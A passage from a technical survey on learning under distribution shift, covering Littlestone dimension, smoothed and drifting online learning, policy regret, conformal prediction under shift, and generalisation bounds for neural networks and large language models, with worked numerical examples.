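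After 20 rounds that interval is less than a millionth wide, but it still contains thresholds that fit every label. The best rule has therefore made no errors and the learner has made 20. Randomising helps only a little, because the adversary can always choose the label the learner is less likely to predict, so the learner still errs in at least half of the rounds on average. With independent draws from a fixed distribution, 369 examples were enough for an error of 1 per cent.

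The Littlestone dimension of H is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force in this way, one in every round, while some rule in H still fits all the labels. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which the label at each input determines the next input and every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in H. It is at least the VC dimension, because an adversary can present the points of a shattered set in any order. For a finite class of N rules, it is at most log₂ N. If one of 1,000 rules is perfect, a learner that follows the majority of the rules still consistent with the data makes at most nine errors, since each error eliminates at least half of those rules.

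A class is learnable online, for arbitrary sequences, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, as Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) recall in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*. Thresholds and halfspaces both have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the paper uses an easier benchmark. It compares the learner with the best rule in H, counting an error for that rule wherever moving the input by up to γ could make it wrong. For thresholds and γ = 0.01, the regret against this benchmark over 10,000 rounds is at most about 220. An adversary that keeps bisecting the range of remaining thresholds soon has to place its inputs within 0.01 of them, where the benchmark usually incurs errors too. The bound of 220 does not apply to the ordinary benchmark, which counts only the rule's errors on the actual inputs.

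### Smoothed sequences

Bisection requires the adversary to place each input more precisely than the last. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, consider an adversary that can't choose inputs exactly. In each round it chooses a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution, and the input is drawn at random from the chosen distribution. With σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution. As σ approaches 0, the adversary becomes unrestricted. The labels can be arbitrary, so the model may still be misspecified.

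If the base distribution is uniform on [0,1] and σ = 0.01, the adversary must spread each input's distribution over a total length of at least 0.01. Once the threshold is known to lie in an interval one millionth wide, an input falls inside that interval with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

For a general class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that the best regret is of order

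√(T d ln(T/(dσ))),

apart from a smaller additive term, and they give a nearly matching lower bound. The adversary may choose each distribution after seeing all previous inputs and predictions. With 10,000 rounds, d = 1 and σ = 0.01, the formula gives about 370. With σ = 0.0001 it gives about 430, so letting the adversary concentrate its inputs a hundred times more tightly adds only 60 errors. In the density-ratio bound for covariate shift, the same change would multiply the error by 100. The online learner suffers much less because it receives labels from wherever the adversary puts the inputs.

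The algorithm runs exponential weights on a finite set of rules that approximates H. Suppose every rule in H has a neighbour in the finite set that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the base distribution. Under any distribution the adversary can choose, a rule and its neighbour then disagree with probability at most ε/σ. Setting ε = σ/T limits the expected number of disagreements for any one pair to 1 over the whole sequence. For thresholds, the finite set needs about T/σ rules, or a million in the example, but the regret depends only on the logarithm of that number.

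An adversary that reacts to past inputs could still try to steer later inputs towards the places where some rule and its neighbour disagree. Haghtalab and colleagues rule this out by showing that the adversary's inputs almost certainly all belong to a larger sample of independent draws. To see why, suppose we generate each input from 2,000 draws from the base distribution. We accept a draw x with probability σ × (adversary's density at x)/(base density at x), which is at most 1, and use the first accepted draw. The accepted draw has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. Each draw has an overall probability σ of being accepted, so with σ = 0.01 the chance that all 2,000 fail is about 2 in a billion. Independent draws are unlikely to land in a small region many times, and the adversary's inputs can't land there more often than the full sample that contains them.

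### Unknown base distributions

The learner has to know the base distribution to choose the finite set of rules. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, shows that without this knowledge the best regret is of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. In the example with σ = 0.01, losing this knowledge raises the regret figure from about 370 to 1,000. With σ = 0.0001 the formula gives 10,000, which equals the number of rounds. The dependence on σ is unavoidable even if one rule in H is perfect. For some class of VC dimension 1, every learner makes at least about 83 errors on average over 10,000 rounds when σ = 0.01.

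The finite set of rules is also usually too large to list, so calling an ERM routine is more practical. Earlier work showed that plain ERM has low regret on smoothed sequences if the model is well-specified. It can fail when the model is misspecified, as it does on the alternating labels, where the inputs don't matter.

*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) repairs ERM by adding noise. Before each prediction, the learner adds a fresh Gaussian random number, multiplied by the rule's prediction, to each past loss and then runs ERM once. With this noise, a single new label can no longer predictably switch the choice of rule from one extreme to the other. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order d√(T/σ), a factor of √d worse than the best possible. The learner does not need to know the base distribution, σ or T.

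*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner needs computing time of at least order 1/√σ if it commits to a rule in H before seeing each input and can search H only through ERM. This holds even if the learner can sample from the base distribution. The number of rounds it needs, by contrast, grows only as ln(1/σ).

### Slow drift

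Many distributions change gradually, without anyone trying to cause errors. Suppose the examples are independent, but the probability of any event can change by up to Δ from one example to the next. The change may affect inputs, labels or the relation between them, so this setting includes slow concept shift. To find a rule that does well under the current distribution, the learner runs ERM on the most recent r examples.

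1. With r examples and VC dimension d, the sampling error is of order √(d/r).
2. The oldest example comes from a distribution that differs from the current one by at most about rΔ, so staleness adds an error of at most that order.
3. The sum √(d/r) + rΔ is smallest when r = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), where it equals about 1.9 (dΔ)^(1/3).

With d = 1 and Δ = one in a million, the best window has about 6,300 examples, and the sum is about 0.019, ignoring the constants in steps 1 and 2. Including older data would increase the sum, so the error does not approach zero however long the learner waits. Halving the sum requires drift that is eight times slower. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, report that this cube-root rate is the best possible in general.

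The formula for r requires a known limit on the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal remove this requirement, although the learner has only one example from each distribution and so can't measure the drift directly. Their method starts with r = 1.

1. For every rule in H, compare the average loss on the last r examples with the average loss on the last 2r.
2. If the largest difference is at most four times the allowance for sampling error, double r and repeat.
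3. Otherwise stop, and learn from the last r examples.

A large difference shows that the distribution has moved noticeably within the last 2r examples. If the difference is small and the constants in the proof are large enough, doubling the window reduces sampling error by at least as much as it increases the error from drift. With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window. If the distribution doesn't drift, the method uses at least half of the data and does almost as well as an ordinary learner.

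The guarantee depends on the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window, which can be much less than the total movement. If the distribution alternates between two similar states, a long window remains safe. But the constant in the proof is large, and finding the largest difference over all rules can be computationally hard. The examples must also be independent, which excludes an environment that reacts to the learner.

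### When is learning possible at all?

Each of these guarantees assumes a particular condition, such as smoothness or slow drift. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, instead asks which sequences of inputs allow learning at all, and whether one method can succeed on all of them. The inputs may come from any random process, and a fixed but arbitrary function labels them without noise. A method succeeds if its long-run average loss approaches zero, however slowly, which is weaker than a PAC guarantee.

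Suppose first that the labels stop after n training examples. Hanneke's condition requires that, for any division of the input space into countably many cells, the long-run share of inputs in cells that the first n inputs missed shrinks to zero as n grows. The reasoning resembles that of Valiant's urn. Independent draws from a fixed distribution satisfy the condition, as do all stationary processes (those whose probabilities do not change over time) and many processes whose probabilities never stabilise.

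Hanneke proves that learning is possible exactly when this condition holds. If the input space is, for example, the real line, no single method that fixes its rule after training succeeds on every process that satisfies the condition. A method that keeps adjusting its rule to later unlabelled inputs can succeed on all of them. Hanneke also proves that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process satisfies the condition, so the learner has to assume that it does.

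Online learning is possible for more processes than learning from labels that stop after n rounds. Suppose the input stays at one point for 1 round, at a second point for 2 rounds, at a third for 4, doubling each time. A learner whose labels stop after n rounds will soon face only points it has never seen. An online learner can memorise each point's label after one error, and it sees only 20 points in a million rounds, so it makes at most 20 errors.

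Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved that online learning with bounded losses is possible exactly when, however the input space is divided into countably many cells, the number of cells the data visit grows more slowly than the number of rounds. One method succeeds on every process that meets this condition, which answers a question Hanneke had left open. It predicts the label of the nearest past input but deletes an input from memory after using it twice. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule fails on some of these processes because it can reuse a misleading example any number of times. If losses are unbounded, learning is possible only when the data visit finitely many points, and *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows that plain memorisation is then enough.

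These results give no error bound for any finite number of rounds. They assume that the target function never changes, but it can be any function. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) studies the same questions for targets in a known class, a restriction that can make more processes learnable.

### When no fixed rule is good

Low regret means little if every fixed rule performs poorly. Suppose the label is 0 for the first 5,000 rounds and 1 for the next 5,000, and H contains "always 0" and "always 1". Each rule makes 5,000 errors. Exponential weights, tuned for 10,000 rounds, also makes about 5,000 errors, because "always 1" has more past errors than "always 0" until the final round. Its regret is almost zero, even though it is wrong in nearly every round after the change.

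Tracking regret, also called switching regret, compares the learner with the best sequence of rules that changes at most m times. With two rules, 10,000 rounds and m = 1, there are 20,000 such sequences. Running exponential weights on the sequences instead of the rules gives a regret of at most about 220. One of the sequences makes no errors, so the learner's expected number of errors falls from about 5,000 to at most about 220.

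Listing the sequences quickly becomes impossible, but Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm achieves a similar bound with one weight per rule. After each round it redistributes a small share of the total weight among the rules, so that no rule's weight becomes too small to recover. The bound still rises with the number of changes. For 1,000 rules and 100 changes in 10,000 rounds, running exponential weights on every sequence gives a bound of about 2,500 extra errors, or a quarter of all rounds.

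### When predictions change the data

Regret compares the learner's losses with those of the best fixed rule on the sequence that actually occurred. If the learner's choices influence that sequence, following the fixed rule from the start would have produced different data. Voitovych and colleagues' examples include recommendation systems, whose recommendations change what users do next.

Suppose a shop sets a high or a low price each day, and a rival copies the shop's price from the day before. The shop earns 3 if both prices are high, 1 if both are low, 4 if only its own is low and 0 if only its own is high. A shop that always charges the low price soon earns 1 a day. Charging the high price against the rival's actual prices would have earned 0, so the shop has no regret. But if it had always charged the high price, the rival would have done the same and the shop would have earned 3 a day.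 *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what it would have achieved by taking one fixed action from the start, with the environment reacting to that action. In the example, the shop's policy regret is about 2 a day.

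A bandit algorithm is given only the loss of the action it takes. If losses can depend on all past actions, no such algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The first action might determine all later losses, as when a customer leaves for good after one bad experience, and the learner can't go back and try a different first action.

If an action affects rewards for only the next m rounds, the learner can divide the rounds into blocks longer than m and repeat one action throughout each block. Earlier blocks affect only the first m rounds of the current one, so the learner can use the rest to measure what the action earns when repeated. With blocks of 20 days, the shop would find that high-price blocks earn nearly 3 a day and low-price blocks little more than 1.

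The drawback is that the learner makes fewer separate choices. Suppose an ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of order √T. With blocks of length B, it makes T/B choices, each with a loss of up to B, so its regret is of order B√(T/B) = √(TB). The affected rounds add up to mT/B. For a fixed m, setting B to about T^(1/3) makes the total of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 460 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for √T. Arora and colleagues extend the technique to switching regret, which lets the learner also compete with policies that occasionally change their action.

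## Can prediction sets stay valid with a wrong model and changing data?

Online learning makes no assumptions about the data, but a low-regret learner may still predict badly if every rule in its class is poor. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, has a guarantee that holds however misspecified the model is. The method outputs a set of labels rather than a single label. Its guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, and the user chooses the target coverage, 1 − α. In the method's basic form, however, the guarantee requires that the distribution not shift.

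### Split conformal prediction

The most common version splits the labelled data in two. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes it in four steps.

1. Fit any model to one part of the data, and keep the other n examples for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score that is higher the worse the model fits it, such as the distance between the label and the prediction.
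3. Sort the scores. Let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score would be at most q. With distance as the score, this is the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. With eight or fewer examples, k exceeds n, so q is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

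The proof uses only ranks. It requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof.

1. The model did not see any of these n + 1 examples in training. Since the examples are exchangeable, their scores are too.
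2. If there are no ties, the test score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. The set contains the true label exactly when the test score is at most q, which happens when its rank is at most k.
4. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties can only raise the coverage. The coverage probability is an average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give lower coverage. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) cites a bound for independent draws that limits the average deviation from 90 per cent coverage to about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 calibration examples.

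### What a bad model costs

The proof never uses the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors on the calibration examples, so q is large and the intervals are wide. Suppose again that y = x² without noise and that the inputs are uniform on [0,2]. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.1, the half-width q depends on the model as follows:

- The best constant, 4/3, needs a half-width of 1.91.
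- The best straight line, 2x − 2/3, needs 0.48.
- The true function needs 0.

The intervals for the constant and the line each cover 90 per cent of new labels, and the intervals for the true function cover all of them.

A shift in the inputs can break this coverage guarantee. The line's intervals miss every label with an input below 0.1 or above 1.9, and cover all the others. If the test inputs are uniform on [1.8, 2], coverage falls to 50 per cent for the line and to zero for the constant, but stays at 100 per cent for the true function. Covariate shift does not affect coverage when the scores have the same distribution at every input, but a wrong model usually violates that condition. Concept shift can reduce coverage even for the right model. If the labels change to x² + 1, the true function's old intervals miss all of them.

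### Weighting by a known density ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the coverage guarantee under covariate shift if the learner knows the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) up to a constant factor.

1. The probability that it is example i is proportional to Q(x_i) times the product of P(x_j) over all the other examples. The probabilities of the labels given the inputs are the same in every case, so they cancel.
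2. Dividing by the product of all the P(x_j) leaves w(x_i).
3. The test score is therefore no longer equally likely to have every rank, but we know how likely each one is.

The method gives each calibration score a weight of w(x_i) and assigns the test input's weight to a score of infinity. It sets q to the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches a share 1 − α of the total. In the example, the weight is 10 on [1.8, 2] and 0 elsewhere, so only calibration examples from that interval count. The half-width of the line's prediction interval rises to 0.63, and coverage returns to 90 per cent.

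Weighting the calibration examples reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 100. If a test input's weight exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight, its 90 per cent prediction interval is infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using linear regression and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary intervals with a 90 per cent target covered 90.2 per cent of labels without a shift and 82.2 per cent after an artificial one. Weighting with the true density ratio raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8 per cent, though coverage varied more between splits. If the learner's estimate of the ratio is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, even without a shift.

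### Shifts of unknown form

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound how much coverage can fall when the form of the shift is unknown. The user fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, usually giving recent examples more. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after the test example and example i trade places. Coverage is then at least

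1 − α − (Σ w_i d_i)/(1 + Σ w_i).

If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is 0 and the weights do not weaken the coverage guarantee. If the examples are independent but not necessarily identically distributed, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the test example.

If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per example, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points with equal weights on the last 1,000 examples. Weights that shrink by 1 per cent for each step into the past reduce this bound to about 2 points. Faster decay would lower it further, but would leave fewer examples to set the threshold.

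The bound also holds with distances between the sequences of scores, which can be much smaller than those between the sequences of data. For example, drift in a feature that the model ignores may change the data greatly but barely affect the scores. But the learner cannot calculate the bound without knowing how far the distribution has moved, so choosing the weights requires an assumption about the drift.

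In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) use unlabelled test inputs to estimate the loss of coverage in classification tasks. A classifier can score every possible label of a test input, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This range gives an upper bound on the loss, averaged over all values of α, and the learner can reweight the calibration examples to lower the bound. The bound can be loose, as Correia and Louizos acknowledge, because the range allows for any labelling of the test inputs.

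### Coverage over a family of shifts

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for protecting against many covariate shifts at once. The user chooses a family of possible density ratios, and the method replaces the single threshold q with a function of the input, fitted by quantile regression with the test example included. If the family consists of weighted sums of finitely many fixed functions, a randomised version of the method covers exactly 1 − α of labels under every shift in the family.

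Groups are a special case. For a list of groups, which may overlap, the version without randomisation has coverage of at least 1 − α in each group G and at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × probability of G).

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration examples, coverage in a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population is between 90 and 94 per cent. In the running example, the intervals around the line have a half-width of about 0.34 in the group "x below 1.8" and about 0.63 in the group "x at least 1.8". Both groups have 90 per cent coverage, but the intervals still miss every label with an input below 0.18.

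For richer families, which can approximate any covariate shift, Gibbs and colleagues no longer guarantee the target coverage. Their method instead estimates the coverage under each shift, so the user can see where coverage falls short.

### Why not every input?

Exact coverage at every input is equivalent to exact coverage under every covariate shift, because a shift can concentrate the test inputs in an arbitrarily small region. When inputs are continuous, no method can achieve this for all distributions and still produce useful prediction sets.

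1. Take a region around an input x that has a probability of one in a million. A sample of 1,000 examples misses it with probability 99.9 per cent.
2. The labels in that region could all equal any number y, and the sample would almost always look the same.
3. A method with 90 per cent coverage at x under every distribution must therefore include each possible y in its set with a probability of nearly 90 per cent.
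4. There are infinitely many values of y, so the expected length of the set is infinite.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that the impossibility result for coverage at a fixed input does not affect ordinary coverage, which is averaged over inputs. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility by treating coverage at a fixed input as average coverage over a larger family of distributions.

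Average coverage still limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives this limit from Markov's inequality. If the average miss rate is 10 per cent, at most a fifth of inputs can have a miss rate of 50 per cent or more, and at most a tenth can have a miss rate of 100 per cent. The straight line reaches the second limit, since its intervals always miss on a tenth of inputs and never on the rest.

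Colombo's tighter bound uses the variance of coverage across inputs, which the learner can estimate. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, at most about 1.5 per cent of inputs can have a miss rate of 50 per cent or more. The bound still allows these exceptions, and a shift can put all the test inputs among them.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If labels arrive after each prediction, the learner can correct its sets without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α in the conformal procedure with a working value α_t. Let err_t be 1 if the set in round t misses the true label and 0 otherwise. After each round, the learner sets

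α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ > 0 is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t can stay level only if about a tenth of the sets miss.

The guarantee holds for every sequence, even one an adversary chooses, and has a short proof.

1. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next round cannot be a miss and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next round must be a miss and α_t falls.
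2. No step is larger than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
3. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ × (sum of α − err_t).
4. Rearranging gives

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.005, α_1 = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the right side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The average miss rate is therefore between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, the bound allows an average miss rate of up to 28 per cent.

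A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets unstable. With γ = 0.05, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.0019, but three misses in a row lower α_t from 0.1 to below zero, so the next set contains every label.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method with γ = 0.005 on forecasts of the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. For four of the stocks, the coverage of a version with fixed α strayed far from 90 per cent, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version did well on all 12, and on those four its coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. These results are much better than the theorem guarantees, since its bound is nearly vacuous for a window of that length.

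### Sets that contain everything or nothing

Correct long-run average coverage does not ensure useful prediction sets. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that ignores the data and cycles through infinite and empty sets. For a target of 90 per cent, it outputs nine infinite sets and one empty set in every ten rounds. Its average coverage is exactly 90 per cent at the end of each cycle, whatever the data.

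Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore measure how far coverage is from the target in each round, given the past, and add up the gaps, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. For the cycle of ten rounds, the gap is 0.1 in nine rounds and 0.9 in one, or 0.18 on average. Infinite sets in every round would have a smaller average gap, 0.1, so a small gap does not guarantee useful sets either.

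A small total gap is impossible for arbitrary sequences, so Liang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent, though their distribution may change. Their method divides time into blocks, each three times as long as the last, and sets each block's threshold from the scores in the previous block. If coverage within a block strays too far from the target, the method returns to short blocks. If the scores come from a model trained on separate data and their distribution changes abruptly N times, the total gap is of order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. No method that sets its thresholds from past scores can guarantee a better order.

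For three changes in 10,000 rounds, this formula gives 200, or 0.02 per round, but the constants matter. With the theorem's alarm setting and a 90 per cent target, the alarm cannot sound in the first 10,000 rounds, even if every prediction set misses the true outcome. A practical version needs a more sensitive alarm, which the theorem does not cover.

Gui and colleagues study what is lost by guaranteeing coverage for every sequence when the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution. On such data, sets with exactly 90 per cent coverage in each round miss an average of 1,000 labels over 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of 30, and 100,000 over a million rounds, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 keeps the number of misses within 181 of its target however long it runs. Over a million rounds, chance variation alone would often exceed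 that limit, so the method must keep making its sets too wide or too narrow to compensate.

Suppose the learner must keep the average miss rate within a constant times T^(−β) of α on every sequence. Gui and colleagues prove that the smallest total gap it can then guarantee on independent data is of order T^(max{1/2, β}). Learning the right threshold already produces a gap of order √T, so the constraint does not worsen the order when β is at most 1/2. For larger β, the constraint raises the order to T^β.

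The optimal method runs split conformal prediction on all past scores and intervenes only when the next outcome could break the constraint. It outputs every label if a miss would break the constraint, and the empty set if a hit would. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps can meet the same constraint, but its total gap is of order T^((1+β)/2). For β = 1/2 and T = 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 100 for the optimal method, ignoring constants.

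The optimal method thus satisfies the long-run constraint by using the same uninformative sets as the Trivial Predictor. On independent data with β below 1/2, the average number of these sets stays bounded however long the method runs. If the distribution drifts, the method may use many more, because split conformal prediction weights old and new scores equally. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while satisfying the constraint on every sequence.

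## Do these theorems describe trained neural networks?

Conformal prediction treats the model as a black box, so its guarantees apply to neural networks as well as to linear models. Most of the other guarantees depend on the size of the hypothesis class, which is enormous for a large network. Aaronson and colleagues note that deep networks usually have too large a VC dimension and too few training examples for the standard theorems to explain their success.

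### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed the problem by training networks twice on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all the training labels both times. Its accuracy on new images was 86 per cent after training on the true labels and 10 per cent, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones.

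This rules out any useful VC bound for that network.

1. A VC bound depends only on the training error, the number of examples and the class, all of which were the same in both runs.
2. The bound has to hold for every distribution, including the one with random labels, where the network's error is 90 per cent.
3. It therefore cannot promise an error below 90 per cent for the network trained on true labels, whose actual error is 14 per cent.

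Bounds based on Rademacher complexity also fail, because this complexity is close to its maximum of 1 for a network that can fit random labels. Regularisation, which discourages complicated rules, does not explain the good results either, since two common forms of it raised accuracy on new images only from 86 to 89 per cent.

### Bounds based on compression

A compression bound depends on the rule the learner chose. Before seeing the data, the theorist fixes a code that describes each rule h in L(h) bits, where no codeword is the beginning of another. The values of 2^(−L(h)) then sum to at most 1.

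1. Allow each rule a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)), so that simpler rules get more of the total.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) with at most that probability.
3. By the union bound, the chance that any rule fails is at most δ.

The number of parameters affects the bound only if it makes the description longer. At 32 bits per parameter, the CIFAR-10 network takes about 53 million bits, and the formula bounds the gap between training and true error at 19, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require a description of about 1,440 bits. In principle, the formula can also give different bounds for the two training runs. Random labels for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them almost certainly has no shorter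 description, and its bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description and therefore a smaller bound.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a learner that draws its rule at random from a distribution. They replace the code length with the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior, and this divergence can be smaller than the code length (*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, 2025). *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports an earlier compression result that bounds the error of MobileViT, an image classification network, at 40.9 per cent on ImageNet.

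### Guarantees for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous guarantees for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. It counted each document as one example. Since a training set has far fewer documents than tokens, the models had to be extremely compressed, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

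In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead. The tokens in a document are not independent, but the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, so they could use Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for dependent data. They applied the bound to LLaMA2 models stored at 2 bits per parameter, using a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The model with 7 billion parameters picks the wrong next token at most 47.5 per cent of the time, and the one with 70 billion at most 58.3 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. The larger model has the weaker guarantee because its description is ten times as long, which by the formula above raises the allowance for the gap from about 6 to about 20 percentage points.

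*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound by accounting for the variance of the loss. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, log loss on new tokens exceeds training loss by at most about 1.8 nats (units of natural log loss). Training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing gives about 11. The guarantee is informative but loose. It allows loss to rise from 2 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1/7, to 3.8 nats, which corresponds to about 1/45.

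*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest of these bounds by describing a model through its training instead of its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training text, and a "teacher" trained on real data selects which of it the student is trained on. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and random seed can rebuild it from the list of selections. Each selection takes few bits to record when the two models give similar predictions. The full description takes about 1 bit per parameter, compared with 4 for the compression behind the previous best bounds. With 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, this reduces the largest term in the bound from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. The bound also improves as models grow. When training repeats the same 100 million tokens, the bound is best after about one pass and then worsens, as expected if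 the model starts to memorise them.

All these guarantees apply to the compressed model, which may behave differently from the original. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher.

### Which distribution do they cover?

For their token-level bounds, Lotfi and colleagues keep the contexts that occurred in training and redraw only the next token, so the bounds do not cover new contexts, even from the same source. They argue that the result is still informative because many continuations are usually possible and a model cannot succeed by memorising the one it saw. Across several sizes of GPT-2, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though these models were all from one family.

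A short description does not protect against distribution shift either. For the photographs whose corner pixel is always red, the rule "cat, but swap the answers if the pixel is yellow" takes only a few more bits to describe than "cat". That difference is negligible in a code of billions of bits, so both rules get practically the same guarantee.

The bounds for shifted data don't fill this gap. Even if the 47.5 per cent limit held for new contexts, a density ratio of just over 2 would raise it above 100 per cent. In the photograph example, the two rules agree on all the training data but disagree on all the test data if every test photograph has a yellow pixel. The discrepancy is then 1, so the discrepancy bound guarantees nothing.

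### What benchmarks measure

The theorems establish little about trained networks under shift, so most of the evidence is experimental. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark in which a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and drawings, and is tested on another kind. Well-tuned ERM matched the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which describes the study as a comparison of 14 algorithms on seven data sets, attributes most of the gains reported earlier to inconsistent evaluation. It also reports that performance still fell sharply under shift on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world data sets, even for methods that do well on artificial tasks.

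ERM's good performance may depend on the kind of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds, diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region absent from training but the labels arise in the same way, and correlation shift, where a misleading association in the training data changes or reverses. In the Waterbirds benchmark, an example of correlation shift, most training photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and the network has to recognise the birds on land.

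Specialised methods can do much better than ERM under correlation shift. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its own method, using a few unlabelled test inputs, improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 49.5 per cent on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Some competing methods did worse than ERM. Methods that make the training and test inputs look alike tend to align the backgrounds instead of the birds. The same danger appeared in the earlier examples, where reducing the discrepancy raised λ.

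More training data can also reduce the damage. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses ColoredMNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label. With 500 training images, accuracy on the shifted test was 69 per cent for ERM, 72 per cent for invariant risk minimisation and 82 per cent for a network that saw only grey digits. With 2,000 images, these rose to 90, 91 and 93 per cent, and the remaining advantage of invariant risk minimisation over ERM was about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

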